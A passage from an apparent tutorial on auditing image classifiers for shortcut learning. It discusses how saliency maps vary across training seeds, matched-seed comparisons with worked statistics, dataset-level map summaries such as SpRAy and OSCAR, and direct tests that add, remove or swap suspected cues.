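Choosing examples is a good way to come up with hypotheses. When a fault is rare, looking for strange maps will usually uncover it sooner than sampling images at random. In the horse case, one striking map was enough to make the researchers suspect the source tag, which gave them something specific to test. Atrey and colleagues also recommend using maps to explore and experiments to check the explanation.

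An author who prints a chosen example should say how unusual it is. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where examples fall in the distribution of whatever the researcher is measuring. For instance, a caption could say that, of 2,000 maps, the one shown has the largest share of its saliency on the tag, and that the median share is 2%.

An auditor shouldn't count the images that led to a hypothesis as evidence for it, because anyone who looks through 2,000 maps will find some coincidences. The auditor could instead split the images at random, search freely through one half, and write down the suspected fault before counting how often it occurs in the other half.

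## What does matching random seeds control when two models are compared?

Papers about removing shortcuts often print two rows of heat maps. The top row comes from a standard model and has red patches on the background. The bottom row comes from a model trained to avoid the shortcut, and its red patches are on the object. Readers naturally conclude that the new training method caused the difference.

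But the two models usually differ in more than the method. Suppose the invented hospital group paints over the metal tags in its training images and trains its network again. The second run starts from different random weights and goes through the X-rays in a different order. If the tag's share of the map falls from 12% to 7%, the paint may be the cause, but retraining on the original images might have produced the same fall. Comparing one network of each kind isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

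### How much maps vary between training runs

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this variation. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and changed only the starting weights and the random choices during training. The copies were about equally good, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, the researchers computed the average of the 30 maps and the standard deviation at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is:

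SNR = size of the average map / size of the map of standard deviations

The size of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared values. At an SNR of 1, a single network's map typically differs from the average map by as much as the average map's own size. They repeated this for three networks (VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101) and two datasets:

| Method | ResNet-18 on Imagenette | Range over all six combinations |
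|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.82 to 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.61 to 1.25 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.44 to 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.42 |

Only Grad-CAM had an SNR above 1. For the plain gradient on ResNet-18, the noise was 70% larger than the signal.

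The measure probably favours Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM maps normally contain no negative values. Averaging cancels out random gradients of mixed sign, but not random non-negative values. Maps with every pixel drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of about 1.7, which is higher than Grad-CAM's in four of the six combinations. Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods by structural similarity on four images and got a similar ranking, so the measure may not explain all of Grad-CAM's lead.

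They also averaged the gradients of 50 networks and printed the result beside maps from single networks. For a photograph of a golf ball, the single networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped. The researchers chose these networks for their differences, so the figure shows that such disagreement can occur but gives little indication of how often it does.

They didn't test Score-CAM. It uses the same last-layer activation maps as Grad-CAM, so its saliency maps may vary by a similar amount. But its channel weights come from masked images, which could add more noise.

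Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, changed one thing at a time: the random seed, the order of the training data, or the dropout rate, which is the fraction of units that training switches off at random. One of their tasks was to detect oedema (excess fluid) in 77,483 chest X-rays. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from a map which of two networks it came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy for a pair of networks, then:

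consistency = 1 − the average of 2 × |M − 0.5| over all pairs

A consistency of 1 means the classifier could only guess, and 0 means it was always right. For DenseNet-121 networks on the X-rays, consistency was 0.33 with SHAP maps and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients, so the classifier was right about 83% and 92% of the time. On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network scored 0.05 when only the data order changed, 0.06 when only the seed changed and 0.09 when only the dropout rate changed. Support vector machines, an older type of model with much less randomness in its training, scored 0.94.

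A consistency of 0.33 doesn't mean that the maps overlap by a third. Like the classifiers in *Explainer Divergence Scores*, this one may have picked up faint traces that a person would never see. But Watson and colleagues also show three X-rays where two networks' SHAP maps differ over the lungs, heart and background, and suggest that each network had learned different spurious correlations. To confirm that, someone would have to alter the background and see whether the two networks respond differently. Neither of the study's saliency methods is a CAM method.

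Woerl and colleagues point out that saliency maps can vary between training runs without being wrong. If one run produces a network that recognises dogs by their ears and another produces one that uses the muzzle, faithful maps should differ. An audit of one network therefore doesn't apply to another trained the same way, and a hospital that retrains its network every year needs a new audit each time.

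Later work has found similar variation in other settings. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) notes that runs with similar accuracy may still differ significantly. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes vision transformers trained on the same data with three seeds. In one configuration, each seed led to a different one of three patterns, which the paper calls aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability.

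Some procedures give steadier results. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image makes the maps of networks with different training sets more alike. But the paper also describes a trade-off between stability and fidelity, so more similar maps aren't necessarily better. Results for a whole dataset can also be steadier than single maps. The correlations in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), for example, stayed stable across seeds.

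### What a seed fixes, and what matching does

A training program draws its random numbers from a generator, and the seed sets the generator's starting point. The seed therefore fixes the starting weights, the order of the images, the random crops and flips, and the pattern of dropout, as long as the code stays the same. In a matched design, developers train a standard network and a changed one from seed 1, then another such pair from seed 2, and so on. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends drawing a new seed for each pair and using it for both networks.

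Let A be the map share of some region in a network trained without the change, and B the share in one trained with it. The variance of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if seeds that give a high share without the change also tend to give a high share with it. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other then removes the variation they have in common. With unrelated seeds, the covariance is zero and the variances add. If A and B have the same variance, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 90%.

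Suppose the hospital group trains five matched pairs, with and without painting over the tags. For each network, it measures the average share of the map that falls on the background, meaning everything outside the lungs:

| Seed | Without the change | With the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
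| 5 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.386 | 0.340 | 0.046 |
| Standard deviation | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.026 |

The t statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error. For the paired analysis, the standard error is 0.026/√5, or about 0.012, so t is about 3.9. With five pairs, a value above 2.78 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.014 to 0.078.

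An analyst who ignores the pairing gets the same mean difference but a standard error of √((0.062² + 0.049²)/5), or about 0.035. The t statistic is then only about 1.3, well below the 2.31 needed for significance, and the confidence interval runs from −0.035 to 0.127. With unrelated seeds and the same averages and spreads, the group would need about 13 networks of each kind to reach significance.

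Pairing helps this much because the two columns have a correlation of 0.92. If the correlation were 0.2, the paired t would be about 1.5. If it were zero, pairing would do slight harm, because the standard error would be no smaller and the paired test has a higher threshold (2.78 instead of 2.31). With so few pairs, the t test also depends on the differences being roughly normally distributed. A cruder check counts only the signs of the differences. If the change had no effect, all five would have the same sign in 1 out of 16 such experiments.

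The same ten networks can give very different results depending on which seeds are compared. Comparing seed 1 without the change to seed 2 with it shows a fall from 0.42 to 0.27, while comparing seed 2 without the change to seed 4 with it shows a rise from 0.31 to 0.39. Seven of the 25 possible pairings make the changed network look worse.

### Why one matched pair is a single observation

Matching seeds removes only the variation that the two networks share. The effect of the change can still depend on the seed, as in the table, where it ranges from 0.01 to 0.08. Someone who trained only the pair from seed 4 would overestimate the average effect and couldn't tell, because a single difference doesn't show how much the differences vary.

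Adding images doesn't solve this. Suppose the group makes maps of 10,000 X-rays with the two networks from seed 3, and the difference in background share has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across images. The standard error is then 0.001 and t is 10, which is strong evidence that the two networks' maps differ in average background share. But two networks trained identically except for the seed would probably also differ significantly with that many images. All 10,000 differences come from the same two training runs, so the group can't tell from them whether the paint or chance caused the difference.

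More images make each network's average more precise, which is useful up to a point. In the example, the differences vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.026. The sampling error for one pair is only 0.005 with 400 X-rays, so reducing it further would hardly affect the result. The computing time would be better used on another pair of networks.

A hospital that only wants to choose between two finished networks can ignore the seeds and compare the networks on a large sample of images. The seeds matter if it wants to claim that painting over the tags caused the improvement, or that doing so would help another hospital. Clark and colleagues' 25 networks per version of the data support this kind of claim.

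### When matching fails

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but two programs can use that sequence differently. If the two networks have different architectures, the same numbers become different weights, and the networks have nothing meaningful in common at the start. Even one extra layer can shift every number drawn after it. Developers can partly avoid this by saving the starting weights of the shared layers and loading them into both networks, and by using a separate generator for the order of the data.

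Changes to the data can have the same effect. If the hospital group removed its 4,250 tagged X-rays instead of painting over the tags, the same seed would shuffle a list of 5,750 images instead of 10,000. Each batch (the small set of images used for one update of the weights) would contain a different mix of images, and there would be fewer batches. Painting over the tags keeps the list intact, but if the program picks the paint colour at random from the same generator, every later draw would shift too.

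Hardware can also make training runs with matching seeds differ. For speed, graphics cards often run operations in ways that give very slightly different results each time, and no seed controls this. To measure the effect of each source of randomness, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small ResNet 100 times per source on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images on average when only the starting weights varied, and on the same share when everything varied. When every seed was fixed and only the graphics card's low-level library varied, they disagreed on 10.5%.

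They then removed that source too, which reduces speed by about 15%, and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than 10 percentage points (41.3% and 30.9%). Both ended up at about 90%, but over repeated runs this change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources together.

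Painting over tags is a far larger change than altering the last digit of one weight, and it takes effect from the first batch that contains a tag. If X-ray networks behave like these, two networks from the same seed could end up almost as different as two from different seeds, even on deterministic hardware.

### How much correlation survives

Disagreement between predictions is a different measure from the correlation between map shares, and other studies suggest that matching seeds could help more. Woerl and colleagues trained a group of ResNet-18 networks from the same starting weights and varied only the later random choices. The SNR of the plain gradient was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights also varied.

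If the average map was equally large in both cases, the noise variance fell by 30%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because anything the shared starting weights add to every map is counted as signal. Correcting for this gives about 12%. This rough calculation suggests that two networks sharing only their starting weights would have gradients with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 at a typical pixel.

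*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of coral gene data, supports the same conclusion. It used gradient saliency to select the most important features. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the selections from different seeds on the same training samples scored between 0.00 and 0.06. With the same starting weights but different training samples, they scored between 0.13 and 0.30. The starting weights therefore had a weak effect on the selections even when the training samples changed, though the dataset was tiny.

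In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy and found much higher correlations, from 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 seeds. Under one objective, the interval for the estimated effect on wealth inequality was clearly below zero with paired seeds but included zero without pairing. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the program arrives at, and that adding a basic income rarely changes which one. Image classifiers might behave similarly if the seed determines which of several cues a network learns, but the simulation didn't test this. Sharma also warns that if the correlation were negative, pairing would be worse than using separate seeds.

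None of these studies measured the correlation of map shares from Grad-CAM or Score-CAM. An auditor should therefore plan the number of seeds as if this correlation were zero, then estimate it from the matched pairs. Matching is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work.

Splitting the runs later in training should keep each pair more alike. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically at first and introduced randomness partway through. Accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness began after 50 of 500 passes as when it was present from the start, but the variation gradually shrank as the split came later. The hospital group could train one network per seed on the original X-rays, save it near the end of training, and finish it once with the tags and once without. This would test a correction applied late in training, which may work less well than painting over the tags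 from the start.

### Making the maps comparable

Even with enough seeds, a comparison means little unless both networks' maps are of the same images, from the same layer and for the same class. Software often computes the map for whichever class the model predicts. If one network predicts "pneumonia" and the other "no pneumonia", their maps then explain different scores, and the auditor may mistake the difference between the maps for a difference in what the networks use.

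The maps also need a common colour scale, because stretching each one separately hides its magnitude. Map share hides magnitude too, since a tag worth 1 out of a total of 10 and a tag worth 5 out of 50 both have a share of 10%. For Grad-CAM maps that divide up the logit, an auditor can avoid this by reporting the raw values alongside the shares.

Raw values don't help with Score-CAM, because the size of a network's activations can change without affecting its output. In a plain network such as VGG-16, someone could double the activations of one channel in the last convolutional layer and halve all the weights that carry them onward. Every class score would stay the same, and so would Grad-CAM's map, because the channel's gradients would be half as large. Score-CAM's channel weights wouldn't change either, since they depend only on the rescaled masks and the class scores. But Score-CAM would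 multiply that channel's weight by activations twice as large.

In the earlier example with three channels and logits, doubling the second channel in this way raises the tag cell's share of the map from 8% to 15%. So two networks that give identical outputs for every image can still have different Score-CAM maps. Activation sizes may differ between training runs by chance, which adds variation between seeds that is unrelated to reliance. Averaging over seeds reduces this problem only if the change in training doesn't itself alter activation sizes.

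### Two comparisons from 2026

In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare models to detect shortcuts. They study datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. They hypothesize that a network with few examples of a class, such as speedboats, will rely on whatever those examples share, such as the sea. They trained a reference network on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in each of its 100 classes, and a second network on an unbalanced version. For each test image, they computed the cosine similarity of the two networks' CAMs for the correct class. The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap.

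The similarity was high for common classes and much lower for rare ones. Wan and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as a shift towards shortcuts. They acknowledge that the reference maps aren't ground truth and that low similarity can also come from confusion between classes, noise in training or training that ended at different points. They also normalise the maps, which removes differences in magnitude. They still consider the measure useful because the trend is consistent across common and rare classes.

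That consistency doesn't rule out noise, because training noise may also be greater for rare classes, where a few images determine what the network learns. Matching the seeds wouldn't remove this noise, since the two datasets differ in size. A better control would compare several networks trained on the unbalanced data. If their maps for rare classes agree closely but all differ from the reference, the unbalanced data probably changed what the networks use. If the maps differ from one another as much as from the reference, the low similarity may only reflect instability.

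The control would also show what counts as a low score. Two unrelated maps of random values between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

Wan and colleagues then use CAMs in training, pushing the maps for rare classes towards those the network produces for common classes to which it assigns high probability. Because this training rewards clean maps directly, a cleaner map afterwards is weak evidence that the model relies less on a shortcut. The method also raised the accuracy of five existing methods, trained from scratch, by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points on rare ImageNet classes. This separate evidence suggests that the training helped, though accuracy can improve for reasons other than less reliance on a shortcut.

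The corner-marker demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* involves a much larger effect. Two networks were trained to tell cats from automobiles, one of them with a white square on every automobile picture. That network's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points, from 98.0%, when the square was removed from the test images. The accuracy of the network trained without the square rose by 3 points, from 83.5%. The two networks' Grad-CAM maps of marked images differed just as clearly.

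There was only one network of each kind, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the seed. The 35-point fall also comes from testing the same network on two versions of the images, so it is evidence of that network's reliance whatever the second network does.

The textbook's ranking of saliency methods is less secure. It ranks Grad-CAM above the plain gradient as a trustworthy detector when the marker is absent, because Grad-CAM's maps peaked in the empty corner much more often. But this gap was measured on a single network, and Woerl and colleagues found that plain gradients vary a great deal between runs, so another seed might give a much smaller gap. Repeating the comparison with ten matched pairs would take little compute, since the training set has only 600 pictures.

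## Can maps be measured over a whole dataset?

A person can carefully study 60 heat maps, perhaps 300, but not all 10,000 from the invented hospital group's X-rays. Researchers have therefore written programs that summarize all the maps in a dataset as a few groups, a table or a single number. These summaries remove the temptation to pick flattering examples, but they can't make the maps more faithful.

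### Grouping maps by position

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in their study of the horse photographs. SpRAy takes the LRP maps of many images from one class, links each map to those most similar to it, and looks for clusters of maps that have many links to each other and few to other maps. It returns the clusters and a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, that indicate how distinct they are. A person then has to inspect each cluster and work out what its images have in common.

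For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the remaining two. The tag probably accounted for two groups because its position differed between upright and wide photographs.

SpRAy also led the researchers to an unsuspected shortcut, which they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object. Their neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of other photographs, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the padding. When the researchers changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly, which showed that the network relied on the padding.

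SpRAy compares maps by position, which suits the padding because it was always at the border. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that if a watermark moved around the image, SpRAy would probably split it into several groups, one for each position.

### Averaging by name

Hinns and Martens's alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, combines saliency maps by named image part rather than by position. A second program outlines the parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The method averages the values of the image's saliency map within each part, ranks the parts, and combines the results from all images into one table.

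A part's average map value depends on how images without that part are counted. Suppose 40 of 100 X-rays have a metal tag, with an average map value of 0.010 on the tag, and all 100 show the heart, with an average of 0.006. Averaging only over images that contain the part ranks the tag first. Counting the tag as 0 wherever it is missing lowers its average to 0.004, which ranks the heart first. Hinns and Martens offer both versions. In the second, a part can also rank low just because the outlining program often fails to find it.

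They tested the tables on photographs of horses and zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training images and trained one network for each proportion of watermarked zebras. They then made LRP maps of watermarked test images. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once at least 15% of the training zebras had one, or about 7.5% of all training images. The networks' accuracy was fairly similar on test images with and without watermarks until more than 25% of the training zebras had one.

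This comparison is more informative than a single red patch. All the networks were tested on the same images, so a general tendency of LRP to highlight watermarks should have affected all of them. However, an auditor with one finished network has no such series. The study describes only one network for each proportion, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The accuracy test was also weak if, as the results suggest, only the zebras in the test set had watermarks. Adding watermarks to the horses might have exposed the shortcut sooner.

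Here too, the watermark appeared in the tables only because Hinns and Martens had told the outlining program to look for it. The program worked from a list of twelve parts, and they replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment. An auditor who hadn't thought of watermarks might have left the word out. Outlines also can't capture a cue such as the brightness of the whole image.

### Comparing three models

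OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (December 2025), supplies the comparison that a single network lacks. The auditor must already suspect an attribute, such as the patient's sex or the presence of a tag, and know its value for each image. OSCAR then uses three models:

- The audited model performs the task, and its training data may link the attribute to the label.
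- The attribute model predicts the suspected attribute.
- The balanced model performs the same task as the audited one, but its training data have about the same proportion of positive labels with and without the attribute.

If the audited model uses the attribute as a shortcut, its maps should resemble the attribute model's maps in ways that the balanced model's maps don't explain. OSCAR measures this as follows:

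1. Make a map from each model for every test image, for the class that the model predicts.
2. Divide every map into the same regions, and average the values in each region.
3. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the most important.
4. For each model, take the median rank of each region over all images.
5. Fit a straight line that predicts the audited model's ranks from the balanced model's, and keep the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. Do the same for the attribute model.
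6. Compute the correlation between the two sets of differences.

The result is a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the hospital group suspects the metal tag and divides its X-rays into five regions, with these median ranks:

| Region | Balanced model | Audited model | Tag model | Audited minus predicted | Tag minus predicted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.12 |
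| Right lung | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Heart | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Corner with the tag | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2.4 | −1.2 | 2.88 |
| Opposite corner | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

The line for the audited model is 1.8 + 0.4 × the balanced model's rank. It predicts a rank of 3.4 for the corner with the tag. The actual rank is 1, so the difference is −2.4. For the tag model, the line is 5.4 − 0.8 × the balanced model's rank.

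The products add up to 4.2. The squared differences add up to 8.4 for the audited model and 3.6 for the tag model, so the partial correlation is:

4.2 / √(8.4 × 3.6) ≈ 0.76

The ordinary correlation between the audited model's ranks and the tag model's is only 0.10. Because the audited model also uses the lungs, its similarity to the tag model isn't visible until the balanced model's pattern is removed.

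OSCAR draws the products as a map to show where the agreement comes from. The corner with the tag contributes 2.88 of the 4.2. But the opposite corner also contributes 0.72, because both models rank it as less important than their lines predict. A region can therefore be bright on this map even if the audited model doesn't use it.

The example also shows a weakness of correlation. If the audited model's differences were all half as large, the partial correlation would still be 0.76, because it measures how closely the two patterns match but not how far the audited model has moved from the balanced one.

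### Faces, chests and brains

The OSCAR study tested three datasets: CelebA (celebrity portraits), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and ADNI (three-dimensional brain scans). The partial correlations were high in all of them:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
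| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images into regions. The shortcuts were unusually strong, though. In the training data for the audited CelebA models, 9,950 of 10,000 pictures showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. In ADNI, only 29 of 1,347 scans didn't fit the pattern.

A better test is whether the correlation falls when the shortcut becomes less useful. The researchers raised the share of training images that contradicted the shortcut from 0.5% to 40% in steps. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose, and the partial correlation fell to around zero on CheXpert and below zero on CelebA. On CheXpert, the ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute models hardly changed, so the fall was visible only after removing the balanced model's pattern.

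OSCAR also did better than a common check that uses a simple classifier to test whether a model's internal values contain the attribute. On CelebA, the classifier could predict gender from a ResNet-50's last features with an AUC of 0.982 when the data were most unbalanced and 0.972 when they were balanced. Both models encoded gender, although their accuracy for the worst group was very different.

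The negative values on CelebA are harder to interpret. The OSCAR paper takes them as a sign that the gender cues are in specific parts of the face. But a model trained on data with 40% pattern-breaking examples is already close to the balanced model, so the remaining differences may be small. Since the partial correlation ignores their size, it can be clearly negative even if the model changed little.

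To check stability, the researchers trained 100 copies of each model with different seeds. On CelebA, the partial correlations from Grad-CAM maps were highly stable for ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Results were steadier with LRP for VGG-16 and with Grad-CAM for MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. The other experiments used a single seed, and even unfaithful maps can give stable results.

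The significance test also calls for caution, because it probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. The test shuffles the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce an equally large correlation. But ResNet-50's last layer has only 49 cells for an image of this size, and the software enlarges them before dividing the map into more than 49 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar values, and shuffling destroys that similarity.

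The researchers also tried to correct the models by weakening the features in regions linked to the attribute and strengthening those in regions linked to the task. For ResNet-50 on CelebA, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%. Making the same adjustments at other positions gave 21.1% on average, which is good evidence that the locations mattered. On CheXpert, accuracy in the worst group rose by about 4 percentage points with ResNet-50 and fell by about 1 with Inception v3.

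### Keeping the scores for each image

OSCAR combines all images before it computes the correlation, so a shortcut that affects only some of them can disappear in the median. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead computes two partial correlations for each image. Shortcut alignment compares the audited model with the attribute model after removing the balanced model's pattern. Task alignment compares the audited model with the balanced model after removing the attribute model's pattern.

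Each image then has two small maps showing which regions raised these two scores. A program groups images with similar pairs of maps, either assigning each image to one group or describing it as a mixture of several typical patterns. It outputs a set of patterns, usually eight, with example images and an error rate for each.

To see whether the groups help to find mistakes, Achara and colleagues measured their error rates on half of the test images and used these to rank the other half by risk. They then checked what percentage of all the errors fell in the riskiest 20% of images. Random selection would find 20%. The next table compares the groups, in the version with mixtures, with rankings that use only one of the two alignment scores:

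| Dataset | Network | Groups | Low task alignment | High shortcut alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Transformer | 63.5% | 64.8% | 36.5% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 59.3% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| CheXpert | Transformer | 57.1% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 40.2% | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water) | Transformer | 48.1% | 46.2% | 29.8% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 79.5% | 36.7% |
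| Camelyon17 (tissue from several hospitals) | Transformer | 43.4% | 55.3% | 17.1% |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 46.2% | 53.6% | 19.7% |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions from two sources) | Transformer | 40.2% | 44.2% | 20.7% |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet-50 | 31.5% | 34.5% | 18.8% |

The groups found more errors than random selection in every case, but selecting by low task alignment alone found more errors than the groups in nine of the ten cases. Selecting by high shortcut alignment, which should identify the shortcut, was close to random on Camelyon17 and ISIC2019. Maps of where the models disagreed found about as many errors as the maps of agreement that the method normally uses. The groups are therefore useful for finding mistakes, but these results don't show that they identify the shortcuts behind those mistakes.

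Low task alignment may partly reflect differences between the two models' predictions. Each map explains its own model's prediction, so the maps may differ just because the audited model is wrong about an image and the balanced model is right. An auditor could find those images without maps by checking where the two models give different answers. Achara and colleagues don't report that comparison.

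The flagged images also depended on the training run. When the researchers trained all the models again, only 26% to 53% of the flagged images were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The typical patterns changed very little when only the attribute model or only the balanced model was new.

### Suppressing the flagged regions

Achara and colleagues then hid an eighth of each image, using the groups' maps to choose which squares to cover. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, covering the task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, covering random regions lowered it by 8.7 points, and covering the shortcut regions raised it by 1.3 points. The task regions contained information the model needed.

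The evidence for the shortcut regions is weaker. If these regions contained the shortcut, covering them should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. The gap narrowed in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network. In one of these three, ResNet-50 on CheXpert, covering random regions had almost the same effect (5.7 points, compared with 5.9). Some of the failures could be due to redundancy, since a network can still recognise water when an eighth of the picture is missing. Covering squares also makes the images unlike those the network was trained on, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge.

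Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network worked somewhat better, narrowing the gap in six of the ten cases, by up to 13.8 points. Also strengthening the task regions narrowed the gap in all ten, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, although some of these changes were smaller than the variation between training runs. On Camelyon17 and ISIC2019, most of the benefit seems to have come from strengthening the task regions, so the combined result provides little evidence about the shortcut regions there.

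### The same place but a different cue

OSCAR and its successor compare locations, but two models can rely on different features in the same location. Suppose the hospital group's X-rays have a date stamp right beside the metal tag, and the audited model relies on the stamp while the tag model relies on the tag. Both models rank that corner first, so the partial correlation is high, but painting over the tag would not change the pneumonia score.

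An auditor can also make the opposite error and miss a shortcut because the partial correlation is low. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, almost any part of the image was enough on its own to identify the hospital. An audited model could therefore recognise the hospital from the shoulders while an attribute model recognised it from a corner. Their maps would disagree even though both models used the same attribute.

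Both methods also need images that line up. Cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly line up, and the OSCAR researchers aligned the brain scans with software. In bird photographs, the same region may contain a wing in one picture and sky in the next, so its median rank means much less.

Training the balanced model can also mean discarding most of the data. If the hospital group wanted equal numbers of X-rays for all four combinations of tag and pneumonia, it could use only 1,000 of its 10,000 images, because only 250 of the pneumonia-negative images have a tag. A model trained on so few images might differ from the audited model just because it had less data. An auditor who has labels for the attribute can already compare accuracy between groups without maps or extra models. OSCAR mainly adds a hint about where to look.

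### Would these methods work with Score-CAM?

None of the reported experiments used Score-CAM. SpRAy used LRP, and the main experiments with Segment Attribution Tables used LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition, a closely related method. OSCAR used Grad-CAM by default and was also tested with LRP and a version of LRP for transformers. Its successor relied mainly on those two forms of LRP and repeated some tests with Grad-CAM and two masking-based methods for transformers, ViT-CX and TiS.

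All four methods could use Score-CAM maps. OSCAR's ranks would remove differences in overall scale, because multiplying a whole map by the same number doesn't change the order of its regions. But rescaling a single channel can still change the ranks. In the earlier example with three channels, doubling the second channel without changing the model's output would move the cell with the tag from fourth place to third in the Score-CAM map.

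Score-CAM software that passes class probabilities through a softmax over channels could cause a bigger problem. Its maps are close to a plain average of the activation maps, so OSCAR would mostly compare where the three networks are active. Before using OSCAR with Score-CAM, an auditor should repeat the balancing experiment with the same software and check that the partial correlation still falls as the shortcut becomes less useful.

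## Which tests show reliance directly?

SpRAy, OSCAR and the other dataset summaries are only as good as the maps they summarise. An auditor can measure reliance directly, without the maps, by changing the cue.

### Adding, removing and swapping a cue

Adding a cue to images that lack it shows whether the cue is enough to change the output. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score measures this. The auditor needs a realistic copy of the cue, because a pasted tag may have a sharper outline than a real one, cover part of a shoulder, or change the output just by being unfamiliar. As a control, the auditor can paste a plain bright rectangle of the same size in the same place and subtract its effect. Logits work better than probabilities because a probability that is already 0.99 can barely rise.

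Removing the cue shows whether the output depends on it in images that have it. This test can miss a cue when another one is enough on its own, as with the tag and the date stamp. The auditor also has to fill the gap, and flat patches are not alone in leaving traces. As Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hide and Seek*, blur largely keeps the region's average colour, shifting the hue keeps its edges and texture, and random noise adds visible static. An effect is more convincing if it appears with several fills rather than just one.

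Traces do more damage in training data. If the invented hospital group paints over its metal tags and retrains the network, the paint predicts pneumonia as well as the tags did. The new network could rely on the paint and still pass every test that uses tags. The group can avoid this by painting over the same corner in all 10,000 X-rays.

Swapping works for cues that appear in every image but differ in style, like the laterality markers in DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays. Both images still have a marker afterwards, so the swap doesn't introduce an unfamiliar object or an empty patch. But the patch may also carry some of the surrounding brightness, so a comparison with random patches is useful.

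### Noise in the foreground and background

An auditor who suspects the background, but no specific feature of it, can corrupt all of it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, in which workers had outlined every object. They added random noise either to the object or to everything else, ten times at each of seven strengths. With about 5,000 test images, this came to 350,000 trials per model.

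They summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

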